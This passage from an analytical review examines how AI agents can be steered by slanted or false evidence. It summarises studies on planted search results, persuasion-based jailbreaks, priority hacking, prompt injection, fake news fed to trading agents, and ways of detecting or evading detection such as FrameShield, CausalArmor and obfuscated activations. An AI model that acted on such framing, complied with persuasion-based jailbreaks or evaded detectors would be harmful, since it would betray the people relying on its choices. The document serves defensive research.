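| Dataset | True claim only | True claim and planted search result |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% |

The figures for the claim alone have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the difference for rentals could be noise. The averages also combine models that responded differently to the attack. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro promoted the target on most datasets. GPT-5.4, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite generally ranked it no higher than without the attack, and sometimes lower.

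Some models resisted, and Davidson and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that developers train models to give less weight to search results than to the user's messages. When the same false summary appeared in the user's message, ahead of the listings, it swayed almost every model on almost every dataset. It also helped the GPT-5.4 models that they mostly ignored the claim about the substance or treated it as awkward sales copy.

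The attack also works only if the agent searches. In each company's pair of models, the stronger one looked up the invented term more often, and more reasoning effort generally increased the rate. Both Claude models searched readily. The paper does not establish why strength matters. A stronger model may be better at noticing that a term is unfamiliar, or more thorough about following its instructions. Some of the prompts told the agent to take whatever steps it needed to be confident about the ingredients, which comes close to telling it to search. An agent with different instructions might search less. But the researchers allowed only one search per trial, so some agents that did not look up the term might have done so later.

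When shown the summary and asked whether it was genuine, every model except Grok 4.1 Fast called it fake in at least 98 per cent of trials. But the models rarely raised the issue while ranking products. Claude Opus 4.8, which did so most often, identified the search result as manipulation in at most 10 per cent of its written explanations. In at least one case, it called the summary fabricated and promoted the product anyway. More reasoning effort made little difference to the rankings.

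An agent that refused to believe in any substance it had never heard of would also reject real ones. Davidson and colleagues asked the models to score how real terms seemed, and compared the scores for invented terms with those for real terms that first became public between February and September 2026. A model gave the real term the higher score only 56 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

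This attack goes beyond framing because it relies on false pages. In the clinic example, it would change the agent's estimate of how harmful supplier B's product is, but not the clinic's weights. The task involved products and jobs and wasn't designed to set values against each other. An attacker could try a similar approach with genuine web pages by truthfully stating that a product doesn't have a real hazard, when competing products don't have it either. That would be selective evidence in the strict sense, but the researchers used invented terms because models already have opinions about real ones.

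The listing's position also mattered for the supplement. With the claim alone, the target supplement finished in the top two 39 per cent of the time when it was at the top of the list and 15 per cent when it was at the bottom. For beauty products and job postings, the differences were within the margin of error. A marketplace that sorts its results can therefore give some products at least as large an advantage as the planted page does, without publishing anything false.

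### Sources that agents favour

An agent may also judge an offer by the site that carries it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and several small open ones, on pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source labels. The models had to choose the news story with higher journalistic standards, the better research paper or the better shop. Many consistently favoured certain sources. The larger models had the strongest preferences and largely agreed with each other.

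The models' reliance on journal names is partly good judgment, because a journal's reputation is evidence about a paper that the reader has no time to check. They chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the paper was about medicine and 19 per cent of the time when it was about computer vision.

A harder test used real news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the models tended to choose the same names even though the articles under them had changed. They chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. A specific instruction worked better in a separate test with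 Amazon sellers, where GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time when asked to prioritise price, up from 48 per cent.

These models were fairly old, and they chose from texts the researchers gave them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, most of them newer, that ran their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. The study compared items that met the same requirements and rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 agents preferred some sites in all three areas. Ten favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

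The preference could outweigh the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items where one met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Agent selected the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

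These are medians across the models and areas. Some of the "worse" items may not have been worse, because another model judged each item only by its title and a short extract. An item that didn't mention free delivery would count as lacking it, but an agent that expected free delivery from a familiar shop might be right.

To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues swapped the sites' labels on pairs of equally good items. Depending on the model, agents were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose a product under a preferred shop's name than under an avoided one's. The difference was 27 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

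Training can produce such preferences even when nobody intends them. The team trained three small models to pick the better of two products, and put the name of an invented shop on the better one in 80 per cent of the examples. When the products were equally good, the models chose that shop about half the time before training and 70 to 75 per cent of the time afterwards, because they had learned to treat the name as a sign of quality.

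None of these experiments involved an attacker or a conflict of values. But supplier A can choose where to sell, and selling on a favoured marketplace could help it without any persuasion or false statements. A less honest supplier could imitate a trusted name. Khan and colleagues warn about this risk because models treat similar-looking names and web addresses similarly.

A seller that the agent favours may also gain by leaving information out. When a product page gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. After Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, all five models they tested chose the preferred shop 3 to 28 points less often. They tested only prices, but the clinic's agent could make a similar assumption about labour conditions. Supplier A may do better by saying nothing about its factories if it sells through a marketplace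 that the agent trusts.

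## How does this differ from jailbreaks and prompt injection?

Supplier A could attack the clinic's agent more crudely, with a jailbreak or an indirect prompt injection. For a jailbreak, it could ask the agent to help forge a factory inspection report and add a story meant to get past the agent's training to refuse. For an indirect prompt injection, it could hide an instruction in its price list to order from A and stop comparing. An accurate brochure that dwells on patients contains neither a request the agent was trained to refuse nor a hidden instruction.

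Adversarial framing, jailbreaks and prompt injection differ in what the attacker is trying to change. Any of them can use persuasive wording, so a reader can't tell them apart by the style of the text.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection | Adversarial framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker writes | A request that the model would normally refuse, with wording or context to get it through | Instructions, placed in material that the agent reads | A description of the options, or a selection of facts about them |
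| What changes in the decision | The line between refusing and complying | Whose instructions the agent follows | Which permitted option wins |
| What success looks like | The model does what its developers trained it to refuse | The agent carries out the attacker's task | The agent picks the attacker's option, and would not have done so after a neutral version |
| Whether it breaks a rule | Yes, the developer's | Yes, the agent departs from its principal's instructions | Usually not |

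Whether adversarial framing breaks a rule depends on what the clinic has told the agent. If the clinic has said that no saving justifies a poor labour record, and supplier A has a poor record, ordering from A breaks a rule. Using a brochure to get the agent to place that order is close to a jailbreak, although the rule is the clinic's and not the developer's. If the clinic has asked only for a good supplier, the order breaks no rule.

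### Whose instructions count

Developers can train models to rank instructions by source, using what is called an instruction hierarchy. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the order as system prompt first, then the user's instructions, then retrieved text. An agent that follows this order ignores the hidden line in the price list, because the clinic's request to compare suppliers outranks it.

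The hierarchy helps much less with the brochure, because it settles conflicts between instructions, and the claim that A's prices would let the clinic treat forty more patients is not an instruction. The clinic asked its agent to read what suppliers send, so the agent can follow the hierarchy perfectly and still give patients more weight than the clinic would. Training of this kind may still help somewhat, since a model trained not to follow retrieved commands may also rely less on retrieved claims. Davidson and colleagues suggested something similar for the models that resisted their planted search result.

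Researchers do not always distinguish injection from one-sided evidence. Tang and colleagues define an indirect injection as a hidden instruction in a retrieved document, but their example is a news article that praises a tax policy, claims that every expert agrees and leaves out the critics. The article contains no instructions, so a model that ranked instructions flawlessly could still repeat its slant.

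### Persuading a model to break a rule

Many early jailbreaks used strings of gibberish, ciphers or elaborate role-play to trick the model. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried ordinary persuasion instead. They collected 40 techniques, including framing, from research on how people influence each other. The techniques range from logical appeals and expert endorsement to threats and false information.

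The team trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a given technique, then sent the rewritten requests to other models. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Within ten trials, the attack succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacker could keep switching techniques and needed only one to work, so this figure reflects repeated attempts as well as persuasion. It also doesn't measure how much framing contributed, and all three models are long out of date.

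*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, more controlled test by a team at the Wharton business school with Robert Cialdini, whose seven principles of persuasion also underlie the web attacks in TRAP. The team asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, and paired each persuasive message with a control version that left out the principle. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

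Across the control messages, compliance with requests for the same insult ranged from 2 to 90 per cent. The messages differed in context, such as whether the user mentioned a study, and that difference affected compliance more than any of the seven principles did. A paraphrase baseline shows the same problem in the value experiments.

The team now calls that study preliminary. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked only about making regulated substances, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and message type, 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

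| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (called consistency in TRAP) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Some individual effects were far larger than the average. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, changing who seemed to be asking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6 to 66 per cent on requests involving one particular steroid.

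Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the results depend heavily on how they worded each principle. Unity came second here but last among the web attacks. Commitment also has an advantage because, in the published example, the persuasive version includes an earlier, easier question that the model has already answered, while the control is only the request. The conversation therefore already contains a cooperative answer from the model, which is a bigger change than different wording.

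After a pilot, the team kept only the substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means the decisions were close before any persuasion began. The 16-point rise is therefore weak evidence of how persuasion affects requests that models firmly refuse.

The rise was about 40 points in the earlier study, and Knowledge at Wharton reports the difference as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be true, and the models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But the new study also dropped the insult, which was the easier request, so greater resistance in the models can't explain the whole difference. The three models are also the smaller ones in their families, and none is among the strongest available in October 2026.

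A jailbreak does involve a conflict between two values, being helpful and avoiding harm, but the developers have already decided which should take priority. If social cues can overturn a ranking that a model was trained to keep, they could plausibly shift one that nobody has set. But these cues came from the user, and supplier A's brochure would have less authority than a user does.

### Priority hacking

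Tang and colleagues describe a form of jailbreak that works through a model's values. They picture the model's priorities as a graph, with an arrow from one value or instruction to another if the model favours the first when the two conflict. The arrows depend on the context *C*. In that context, the model ranks A₁ above A₂ if

M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C),

where D is the model's decision and M measures how strongly its output favours each side. M might be a log-probability, for example, but the paper leaves it open.

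How a model ranks its values depends on the context, so someone who writes the context can influence the ranking. In *priority hacking*, an attacker looks for a benign value, such as justice or public health, that the model ranks above safety under some circumstances. The attacker then describes those circumstances and presents a harmful request as a way to serve that value. For example, a user who wants help deceiving someone might say that the deception will expose a polluter. The model complies because of priorities it already has.

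This resembles the weighting model, but the competing considerations differ. Priority hacking sets a benign value against a restriction that should have held, while supplier A's brochure promotes one acceptable value over another. A model that discovers a user invented the polluter can go back to its normal refusal, but the clinic's agent has no default unless the clinic has supplied one.

Tang and colleagues propose that models check a user's story against trusted sources before acting on it. This could expose an invented scandal, but a true story does not make every request acceptable. Even if the polluter is real, the model may still be right to refuse the deception. Checking would help even less against an accurate brochure, because the saving it describes is real. Tang and colleagues also accept that many conflicts between values have no agreed answer that a check could find.

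The paper offers a way to describe these attacks, but it contains no experiments and so doesn't estimate how often they succeed. The arrows in its graphs show which value wins, but not by how much. Two models could have the same graph even if a single sentence would reverse one model's priorities and only a long argument would reverse the other's.

### When an injected instruction fails

An injection usually has to pull an agent towards something unrelated to its task, so the agent is initially very unlikely to choose the attacker's option. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) measured how far injected text moves such a choice. They tested version 1.13.0 of Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that receives a situation and a fixed list of options, and returns its choice and a probability for each option rather than text.

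Wu and Lim adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injections against text-generating agents. Jev sees the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, part of which the attacker has written. It then chooses whether to finish the task, call the same tool again or call the tool the attacker wants. The study therefore measures whether Jev chooses a specific action the attacker has targeted, though none of the actions was carried out. The attacker's goal conflicted with the user's task, but the cases were not designed as value tradeoffs.

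The injected instructions raised the probability of the attacker's option by 0.043 on average, but that option won in only 9 cases, or 1.8 per cent. When the researchers added a familiar phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, along with a marker of importance, the average rise fell to 0.009 and the attacker's option never won. A follow-up test separated the two additions, and the phrase accounted for most of the drop. Wu and Lim do not establish why, but such phrases are common in published attacks and rare in ordinary tool results, so Jev may have learned to associate them with attacks.

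Calling the injected text "directly related" to the tool result raised the attacker's chance of success by just 0.003 compared with a neutral introduction. A similar label had a much larger effect in Wang, Yao and colleagues' study of image questions. The two experiments used very different models, and the injected commands were irrelevant to the user's request however they were labeled.

Wu and Lim then gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities and 24 attempts to improve each text, and the number of successful cases rose from 9 to 18. The results fit the idea that close decisions are the easiest to move. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases where the safe options had led the attacker's by no more than 0.1 before these improvements, but in only 5 of the 497 cases where the lead was larger.

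This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and Lim measured the lead with the original attack in place, and that attack had already succeeded in nine cases. All 13 close cases also involve the same attacker goal, dispatching emergency services. The five other successes suggest that the attacker's share of the text also matters. Four came from the 29 cases in which the attacker had written most of the tool result, and only one came from the 468 in which the attack was part of a longer result. If so, supplier A should have more influence when the clinic's agent reads little besides A's brochure.

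In a value tradeoff, supplier A may start only slightly behind supplier B, so a small push could be enough to change the choice. In most of these 510 cases, a small push was not enough. But the average of 0.043 does not show how large the push would be in a choice between suppliers. It includes the few cases in which the attacker succeeded outright, and it measures the effect of a command to call an unrelated tool, which is not an argument about suppliers.

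### False news for a trading agent

Attackers can steer an agent with text that looks like ordinary evidence, even when commands fail. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) separates attacks on an agent's "control plane" (its instructions, role and tools) from attacks on its "data plane" (the information it acts on). Its main test used a GPT-4o mini agent that reads market data and news about a stock, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much. Wang and Saxena added text to the news for 15 US stocks and ran the agent on historical prices, without placing real orders.

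The table shows how often each kind of text changed the decision.

| Text added to the news | Plane | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| An invented news event | Data | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | Data | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | Data | 62% |
| A one-sided list of invented evidence | Data | 53% |
| Claims about market sentiment | Data | 51% |
| A false claim to authority or a new role | Control | 23% |
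| An attempt to alter the instructions | Control | 17% |
| An attempt to bypass the trading policy | Control | 9% |
| An attempt to manipulate tools | Control | 7% |

Fabricated information changed 62 per cent of decisions, while the control-plane texts changed 14 per cent. The second figure is slightly low because some of those texts tried to manipulate tools, and the agent had none. Excluding them raises it only to 16 per cent. This result does not show that trading agents resist injection in general, because the researchers used a fixed set of instruction-style messages in the news feed and did not tune them to this agent.

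"Success" here means any change in the action or the quantity, whether or not it suited the attacker. This matters when reading the results for invented indicators, which changed 91 per cent of decisions when the agent was about to hold but 12 per cent when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena's explanation is that false indicators cannot contradict a purchase that the real ones support. A simpler one is that the invented indicators recommended buying, so an agent that was about to buy had nothing to change. In a separate test with 22 texts about invented events, 87 per cent of the successful changes went in the intended direction.

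Wang and Saxena presented 12 of their most effective items as ordinary headlines to four models, and each model changed between 46 and 72 per cent of its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it had ignored all of these items when they appeared at the end of the news under a label marking them as adversarial. GPT-5 changed 45 per cent of its decisions in a smaller test with the label.

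The trading agent broke none of its own rules, because its operator had told it to act on news. Adversarial framing also works without the agent breaking its rules, and an instruction hierarchy offers little protection against framing or false news. But false news works by fabrication rather than framing. A trader who hears that a company's chief executive has been arrested ought to reconsider, and the agent's mistake is to believe the report without checking it. Profit was also the agent's only goal, so no values were in conflict. Even the "selective evidence" category consists of invented facts, and the published example tells the agent to consider nothing else. The claims about sentiment come closest to framing, since they mention no particular event, but they also misstate what other traders think.

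One small experiment does hold the central claim constant. A false report of an arrest changed the agent's decision in every run when it named a source and sounded urgent, and in none when the researchers removed either the source or the urgency. The test covered one stock with five runs per version, so a difference this large may not hold more widely. Attributing the claim to investigators also adds information, because a reader has more reason to believe them than an anonymous post. Urgent wording adds much less information, so its effect is better evidence that presentation alone can matter.

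### Texts that combine attacks

A brochure that ends with "order today" contains a command, but most readers would not call it a prompt injection. If the clinic's agent chooses supplier A, a tester could find out why by running the agent on four versions of the brochure: a neutral one, one with only the command, one with only the persuasive description, and one with both. If the description works without the command, framing alone is enough to steer the agent's choice.

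The word "framing" can also mislead because *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) uses it for injected instructions that make leaking a secret look like a routine part of the agent's task. That attacker still wants the agent to do something its principal has forbidden. Rahman and Kim found that rewording got such instructions past several defences, but a dedicated injection detector and isolating the agent's capabilities both still worked. The clinic could isolate its agent in the same way, but the agent must still be able to order from either supplier, and isolation does not determine which one it picks.

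## Can framing manipulation be detected?

A dedicated detector still caught the reworded injections in Rahman and Kim's tests, so the clinic might hope a similar tool would catch supplier A's brochure. Such a tool could inspect the brochure's text, the model's internal state, the brochure's influence on the order, or the agent's behaviour when the same choice is worded differently.

### What a text filter can find

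Developers train injection detectors on known attacks, so the detectors learn to recognise commanding language and phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier orders. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many defences almost completely stop attacks with this wording but give limited protection when an attack reads like routine office work. One text that got past a detector called PromptArmor describes sending a company's internal messages to an outside website as a step in an audit procedure.

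That text still describes an action the agent should not take, so a better detector might learn to catch it. Supplier A's brochure describes prices and patients, and the only action it encourages is an order the clinic has already authorised its agent to place.

Content filters look for harmful subject matter, such as fraud or violence. In tests by Farzam and colleagues, a filter called LlamaGuard was 53 to 76 per cent accurate on jailbreaks that wrapped a harmful request in a plausible story. An accurate brochure contains no harmful request to detect, and neither did the invented headlines that misled the trading agent. Selective evidence is no easier to filter because, as Usman points out, when every document is ordinary, there is no malicious string to remove.

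A stricter filter also removes material the agent needs. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called PiGuard on a simulated retail agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, while an attacker planted commands in the product catalogue. PiGuard cut the attack success rate from 89 to 6 per cent. But it also blocked legitimate text, and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 74 to 55 per cent.

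The clinic could instead train a filter to recognise slanted writing, but almost every supplier writes to sell. Suppose the filter labelled 95 per cent of ordinary brochures as slanted, and 99 per cent of those written to steer an agent. A positive result would then be only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, times as likely for an attack as for an ordinary brochure. Even if the filter always judged the style correctly, the clinic would learn almost nothing about whether a brochure was an attack.

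### Signals inside the model

Other methods read the model's hidden state. *CounterSteer* (2026) hypothesizes that when a model acts on an injected command, its hidden state contains a signal meaning roughly "treat this as an instruction". The method locates this signal by comparing injections that the model followed with injections it resisted, then subtracts the signal from everything the agent reads through its tools. This is meant to stop the agent from obeying the command while keeping the information in it. If supplier A's brochure contains no instruction, there may be no such signal to subtract.

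Farzam and colleagues built FrameShield, a jailbreak detector that looks for a signal of framing. To train it, they needed pairs of prompts that differed only in goal or only in framing, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite jailbreaks and harmless requests from existing collections, changing one and keeping the other. For example, the same film-script framing might surround a request for help with cheating in an exam or for advice on protecting copyrighted work. Including the bare requests, they had 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs that share a goal and 89,000 that share a framing.

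The next component, ReDAct, is a small neural network attached to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. It converts the model's hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers, v_g for the goal and v_f for the framing. Its training minimises

L = L_contrastive + 0.5·L_orth + L_recon.

- L_contrastive is low when prompts that share a goal have similar values of v_g and prompts with different goals have dissimilar ones. It treats framing and v_f in the same way.
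- L_orth is the average of (v_g · v_f)². It discourages the two lists from carrying the same information.
- L_recon is the squared error when another network tries to rebuild the original hidden state from the two lists. It discourages ReDAct from throwing information away.

Framing and goal are only partly separated. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing accounts for 22 per cent of the variance in v_f, and its goal accounts for 18 per cent. For Mistral 7B, the main text gives 23 and 19 per cent, while an appendix gives 25 and 26. Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap on purpose, because not every goal fits every framing. But this overlap means FrameShield may be responding partly to harmful goals, which are absent from text such as a brochure.

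The detector compares each new prompt with about 1,200 harmless ones. It subtracts their average, μ, from the prompt's v_f, and rescales the result with a matrix W so that every direction has the same variance:

z = W(v_f − μ).

It then sets aside the directions that account for 80 per cent of the variation among the harmless prompts, and measures what remains:

s = ‖z − PPᵀz‖².

Here PPᵀz is the part of z that lies in those usual directions. A high score means the framing is unusual in ways that harmless prompts rarely are. FrameShield flags any prompt that scores above the 95th percentile, so about 5 per cent of harmless prompts should cause a false alarm. One version uses the model's final layer, and the other uses the layer that best separated 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones.

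Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. They do not report false positives, but we can estimate them from these two scores if about half of the test prompts were harmful. The published scores are consistent with one another only if the share was close to half, assuming every model faced the same mix. At the final layer of Llama 2 7B, the detector had an accuracy of 58 per cent and an F1 of 0.70. That is 42 errors in 100 prompts, and solving 2*x*/(2*x* + 42) = 0.70 gives *x* = 49 harmful prompts caught. With an even split, the detector would have missed one of the 50 harmful prompts and flagged 41 of the 50 harmless ones.

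The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets, and the false-alarm rates that this calculation implies. The published scores are rounded, so each rate could be off by up to seven percentage points. JBShield is an earlier detector that also reads the hidden state.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, final layer | Implied false alarms | FrameShield, selected layer | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
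| Llama 3 8B | 75% (0.75) | 82% (0.79) | 4% | 76% (0.69) | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% (0.76) | 58% (0.70) | 82% | 80% (0.79) | 15% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% (0.63) | 67% (0.75) | 65% | 81% (0.79) | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% (0.67) | 76% (0.79) | 38% | 81% (0.82) | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% (0.75) | 79% (0.74) | 2% | 76% (0.69) | 1% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% (0.62) | 66% (0.74) | 65% | 74% (0.65) | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% (0.68) | 79% (0.76) | 8% | 94% (0.93) | about 0% |
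| Qwen3 4B | 70% (0.74) | 76% (0.75) | 20% | 89% (0.87) | about 0% |

FrameShield is more accurate than JBShield in all but one comparison, but the final-layer version seems to have flagged most of the harmless prompts on three models. The selected-layer version raised fewer false alarms, but on Llama 3, Mistral and the smallest Qwen model it caught only about half of the harmful prompts. The threshold is based on the assumption that harmless prompts' scores follow a particular distribution, and a poor fit could explain why false alarms were sometimes so far above 5 per cent.

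The best result also depended on the reference prompts covering the same categories as the requests. When they did not, accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 94 to 65 per cent, although on some other models it rose. JBShield has a similar weakness. *JBSHIELD* reports an average accuracy of 95 per cent, but the method reached only 59 to 75 per cent on Farzam and colleagues' prompts. Attackers can reduce detection further by adapting to the detector. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) cut one kind of activation detector's detection rate from 100 per cent to zero, while 90 per cent of their jailbreaks still worked.

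Farzam and colleagues built FrameShield to catch harmful requests and did not test it on choices between acceptable options. A detector of unusual framing may not flag a sales brochure, because promotional writing is normal in brochures. The researchers could train a new version on pairs of brochures that present the same offer differently, but it would still need a way to tell ordinary selling from an attack. The clinic also could not install such a detector on most commercial models, because their providers do not give customers access to the hidden state.

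### How much did the brochure drive the order?

Causal attribution measures how much a document contributed to an action. CausalArmor does this when an agent is about to take a consequential step, such as sending a message or changing a file. It removes one piece of the context at a time and recalculates the probability of the proposed action. For an action Y and a context C, the influence of a piece X is

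Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

CausalArmor divides each result by the length of the action's text, to make actions of different lengths comparable. It then raises an alarm if an outside document S satisfies

Δ_S > Δ_U − τ,

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the operator sets. With τ at zero, the alarm sounds when a document has more influence than the request. Another model then removes any instructions from that document, CausalArmor deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent decides again. Because many commercial models do not reveal the necessary probabilities, a smaller open model estimates them.

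In the retail test also used to evaluate PiGuard, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 89 to 4 per cent, and the agent still completed 71 per cent of its tasks when there was no attack. The test measured actions and the attacker had a chosen target, but the attack was an injection and involved no conflict between values.

The clinic's choice is harder for this method. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

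| What the agent reads | Probability of ordering from A |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.60 |
| Everything, with the brochure in plain wording | 0.45 |
| Everything except the brochure | 0.30 |
| Everything except the clinic's request | 0.01 |

The brochure's influence is log(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, and the request's influence is log(0.60/0.01), or 4.09. The brochure accounts for much of the agent's choice of supplier, but there is no alarm at τ = 0 because the agent would have had little reason to order anything without the request.

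A stricter margin doesn't solve the problem. At τ = 3.5, the persuasive brochure triggers an alarm because its influence of 0.69 is more than 4.09 − 3.5 = 0.59. But the plain version also triggers one, because its influence of 0.41 is more than 3.81 − 3.5 = 0.31. The agent needs supplier A's prices, so removing any document that contains them will change its decision.

The framing contributes log(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, which in this example is enough to raise supplier A above even odds. To measure that contribution, a test has to reword the brochure rather than remove it. Kim and colleagues mention tests that preserve meaning as possible future work. They also acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several documents, so that removing any one changes little. They consider this difficult with commands, but it may be easier with arguments, since five customer reviews can each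 make the same point. Removal tests also cannot measure the effect of the eight inspections that supplier A left out.

AttriGuard intervenes more gently, rerunning the agent's latest step after weakening anything in the outside material that works as a command, while trying to keep the facts. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, AttriGuard blocks the original action. In tests with four models, no fixed attack succeeded. An attacker who knew the defence and could keep refining the text succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with at least 29.5 per cent against the other defences in that test.

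If supplier A's brochure contains no command, the agent will probably place the same order in this rerun too. AttriGuard gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The defence covers an attempt to get the email sent to Carol, but the page may legitimately determine whether it goes to Alice or Bob. The clinic's choice is less clear-cut, because its agent may use the brochure as evidence but should not let it determine how much weight each criterion gets. AttriGuard checks for commands, so it cannot tell these two kinds of influence apart.

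### The mirrored-frame check

The clinic could also test whether the agent's decision changes when the same facts are presented differently. Another model would extract the facts from the documents and write three versions of the choice. One would be neutral, one would emphasise supplier A's advantages, and one would emphasise supplier B's. The agent would decide on each version separately, without being able to place an order. If it gave the same answer every time, the purchase would go ahead. Otherwise, a person would review the case.

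To check for framing manipulation, a reviewer should compare the agent's original decision with the one it makes from a neutral version of the same material. If the agent chose A after reading the original brochure but chooses B after reading the neutral version, the presentation may have made the difference. The reviewer doesn't need to access the model's hidden state or identify an attacker.

Such a check will raise many false alarms because models sometimes change their decisions when a prompt is merely reworded. *Framing Matters* did not test this kind of check, but its paraphrases flipped about 18 per cent of decisions by small models from 2024. At that rate, if the clinic compared the original decision only with the neutral version, it would escalate roughly 1,800 of every 10,000 decisions that involved no manipulation.

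Each additional version gives the answers another chance to disagree. With three rewritten versions and an 18 per cent flip rate for each, the clinic would escalate 18 per cent of clean decisions if the same ones flipped every time, and 45 per cent (1 − 0.82³) if the flips were independent. The true figure should lie between these, because close decisions flip repeatedly. Taking the majority answer from several runs of each version would not remove the problem, since the study already based each decision on ten answers.

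The rate also depends on the subject. Paraphrasing the scenario text flipped the answers to 12 to 14 per cent of moral dilemmas, depending on the model, but 26 to 34 per cent of medical triage cases. Larger models may do better. In the Reddit disputes, trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. At that rate, comparing each decision with one edited version would cause about 750 escalations per 10,000 decisions.

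These estimates cover only neutral rewording, but the mirrored versions contain real framing. Value-tinted narration flipped about 41 per cent of decisions in the same small models, so mirrored frames of similar strength could send about two in five clean decisions to a reviewer. The clinic would then be measuring whether its agent can be steered rather than whether someone has steered it.

Some of those alarms would still be useful. If the agent's answer changes with the emphasis, the clinic probably hasn't said clearly enough how much each value counts, and it may want to decide that itself. A clinic that mainly wants to catch attacks could use only the neutral comparison.

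Both forms of the check can miss selective evidence. Any inspections that supplier A withholds will be missing from every version, and the agent may choose A every time. The model that rewrites the documents can also carry over the brochure's slant, particularly if the brochure is its main source. It could look up missing facts elsewhere, but the check would then add new evidence as well as change the presentation.

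### Testing an agent before deployment

A clinic can also find out in advance whether one-sided evidence is likely to sway its agent. Usman's *counterfactual evidence audit* does this with two opposing sets of five documents. It uses the same six remote-work decisions as Usman's larger tests, scored from 0 for office-centred to 2 for remote. The agent decides after reading five pro-office arguments, and a fresh run decides after five pro-remote arguments of matching strength. The audit averages the difference over *n* paired runs:

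Δ⁽⁵⁾ = (1/*n*) Σ (Y_office − Y_remote).

A result of −1 means switching from pro-remote to pro-office documents moved the decision one full step towards the office. The audit uses this number, unchanged, to predict the effect of 45 documents the agent has not yet seen. It flags a model-decision pair as susceptible if the difference is at least 0.20 in either direction.

Usman fixed the procedure before testing it on six decisions in each of three model families (LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus), for 18 combinations. The rank correlation between the five-document and 45-document effects was 0.855, where 1 would mean that the audit put all 18 in the right order. The audit's predictions were off by 0.167 of a step on average, compared with 0.436 for a forecast that the documents would have no effect.

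| | Susceptible with 45 documents | Not susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the audit | 9 | 0 |
| Passed by the audit | 4 | 5 |

All nine combinations that the audit flagged were susceptible, which gives a precision of 1.00. The audit found nine of the 13 susceptible combinations, a sensitivity of 0.69. Nine flags are too few to rule out false alarms. Even if the 18 combinations were independent, the result would be compatible with a true precision of about 70 per cent. A pass is less reliable than a flag, because four of the nine combinations that passed were susceptible.

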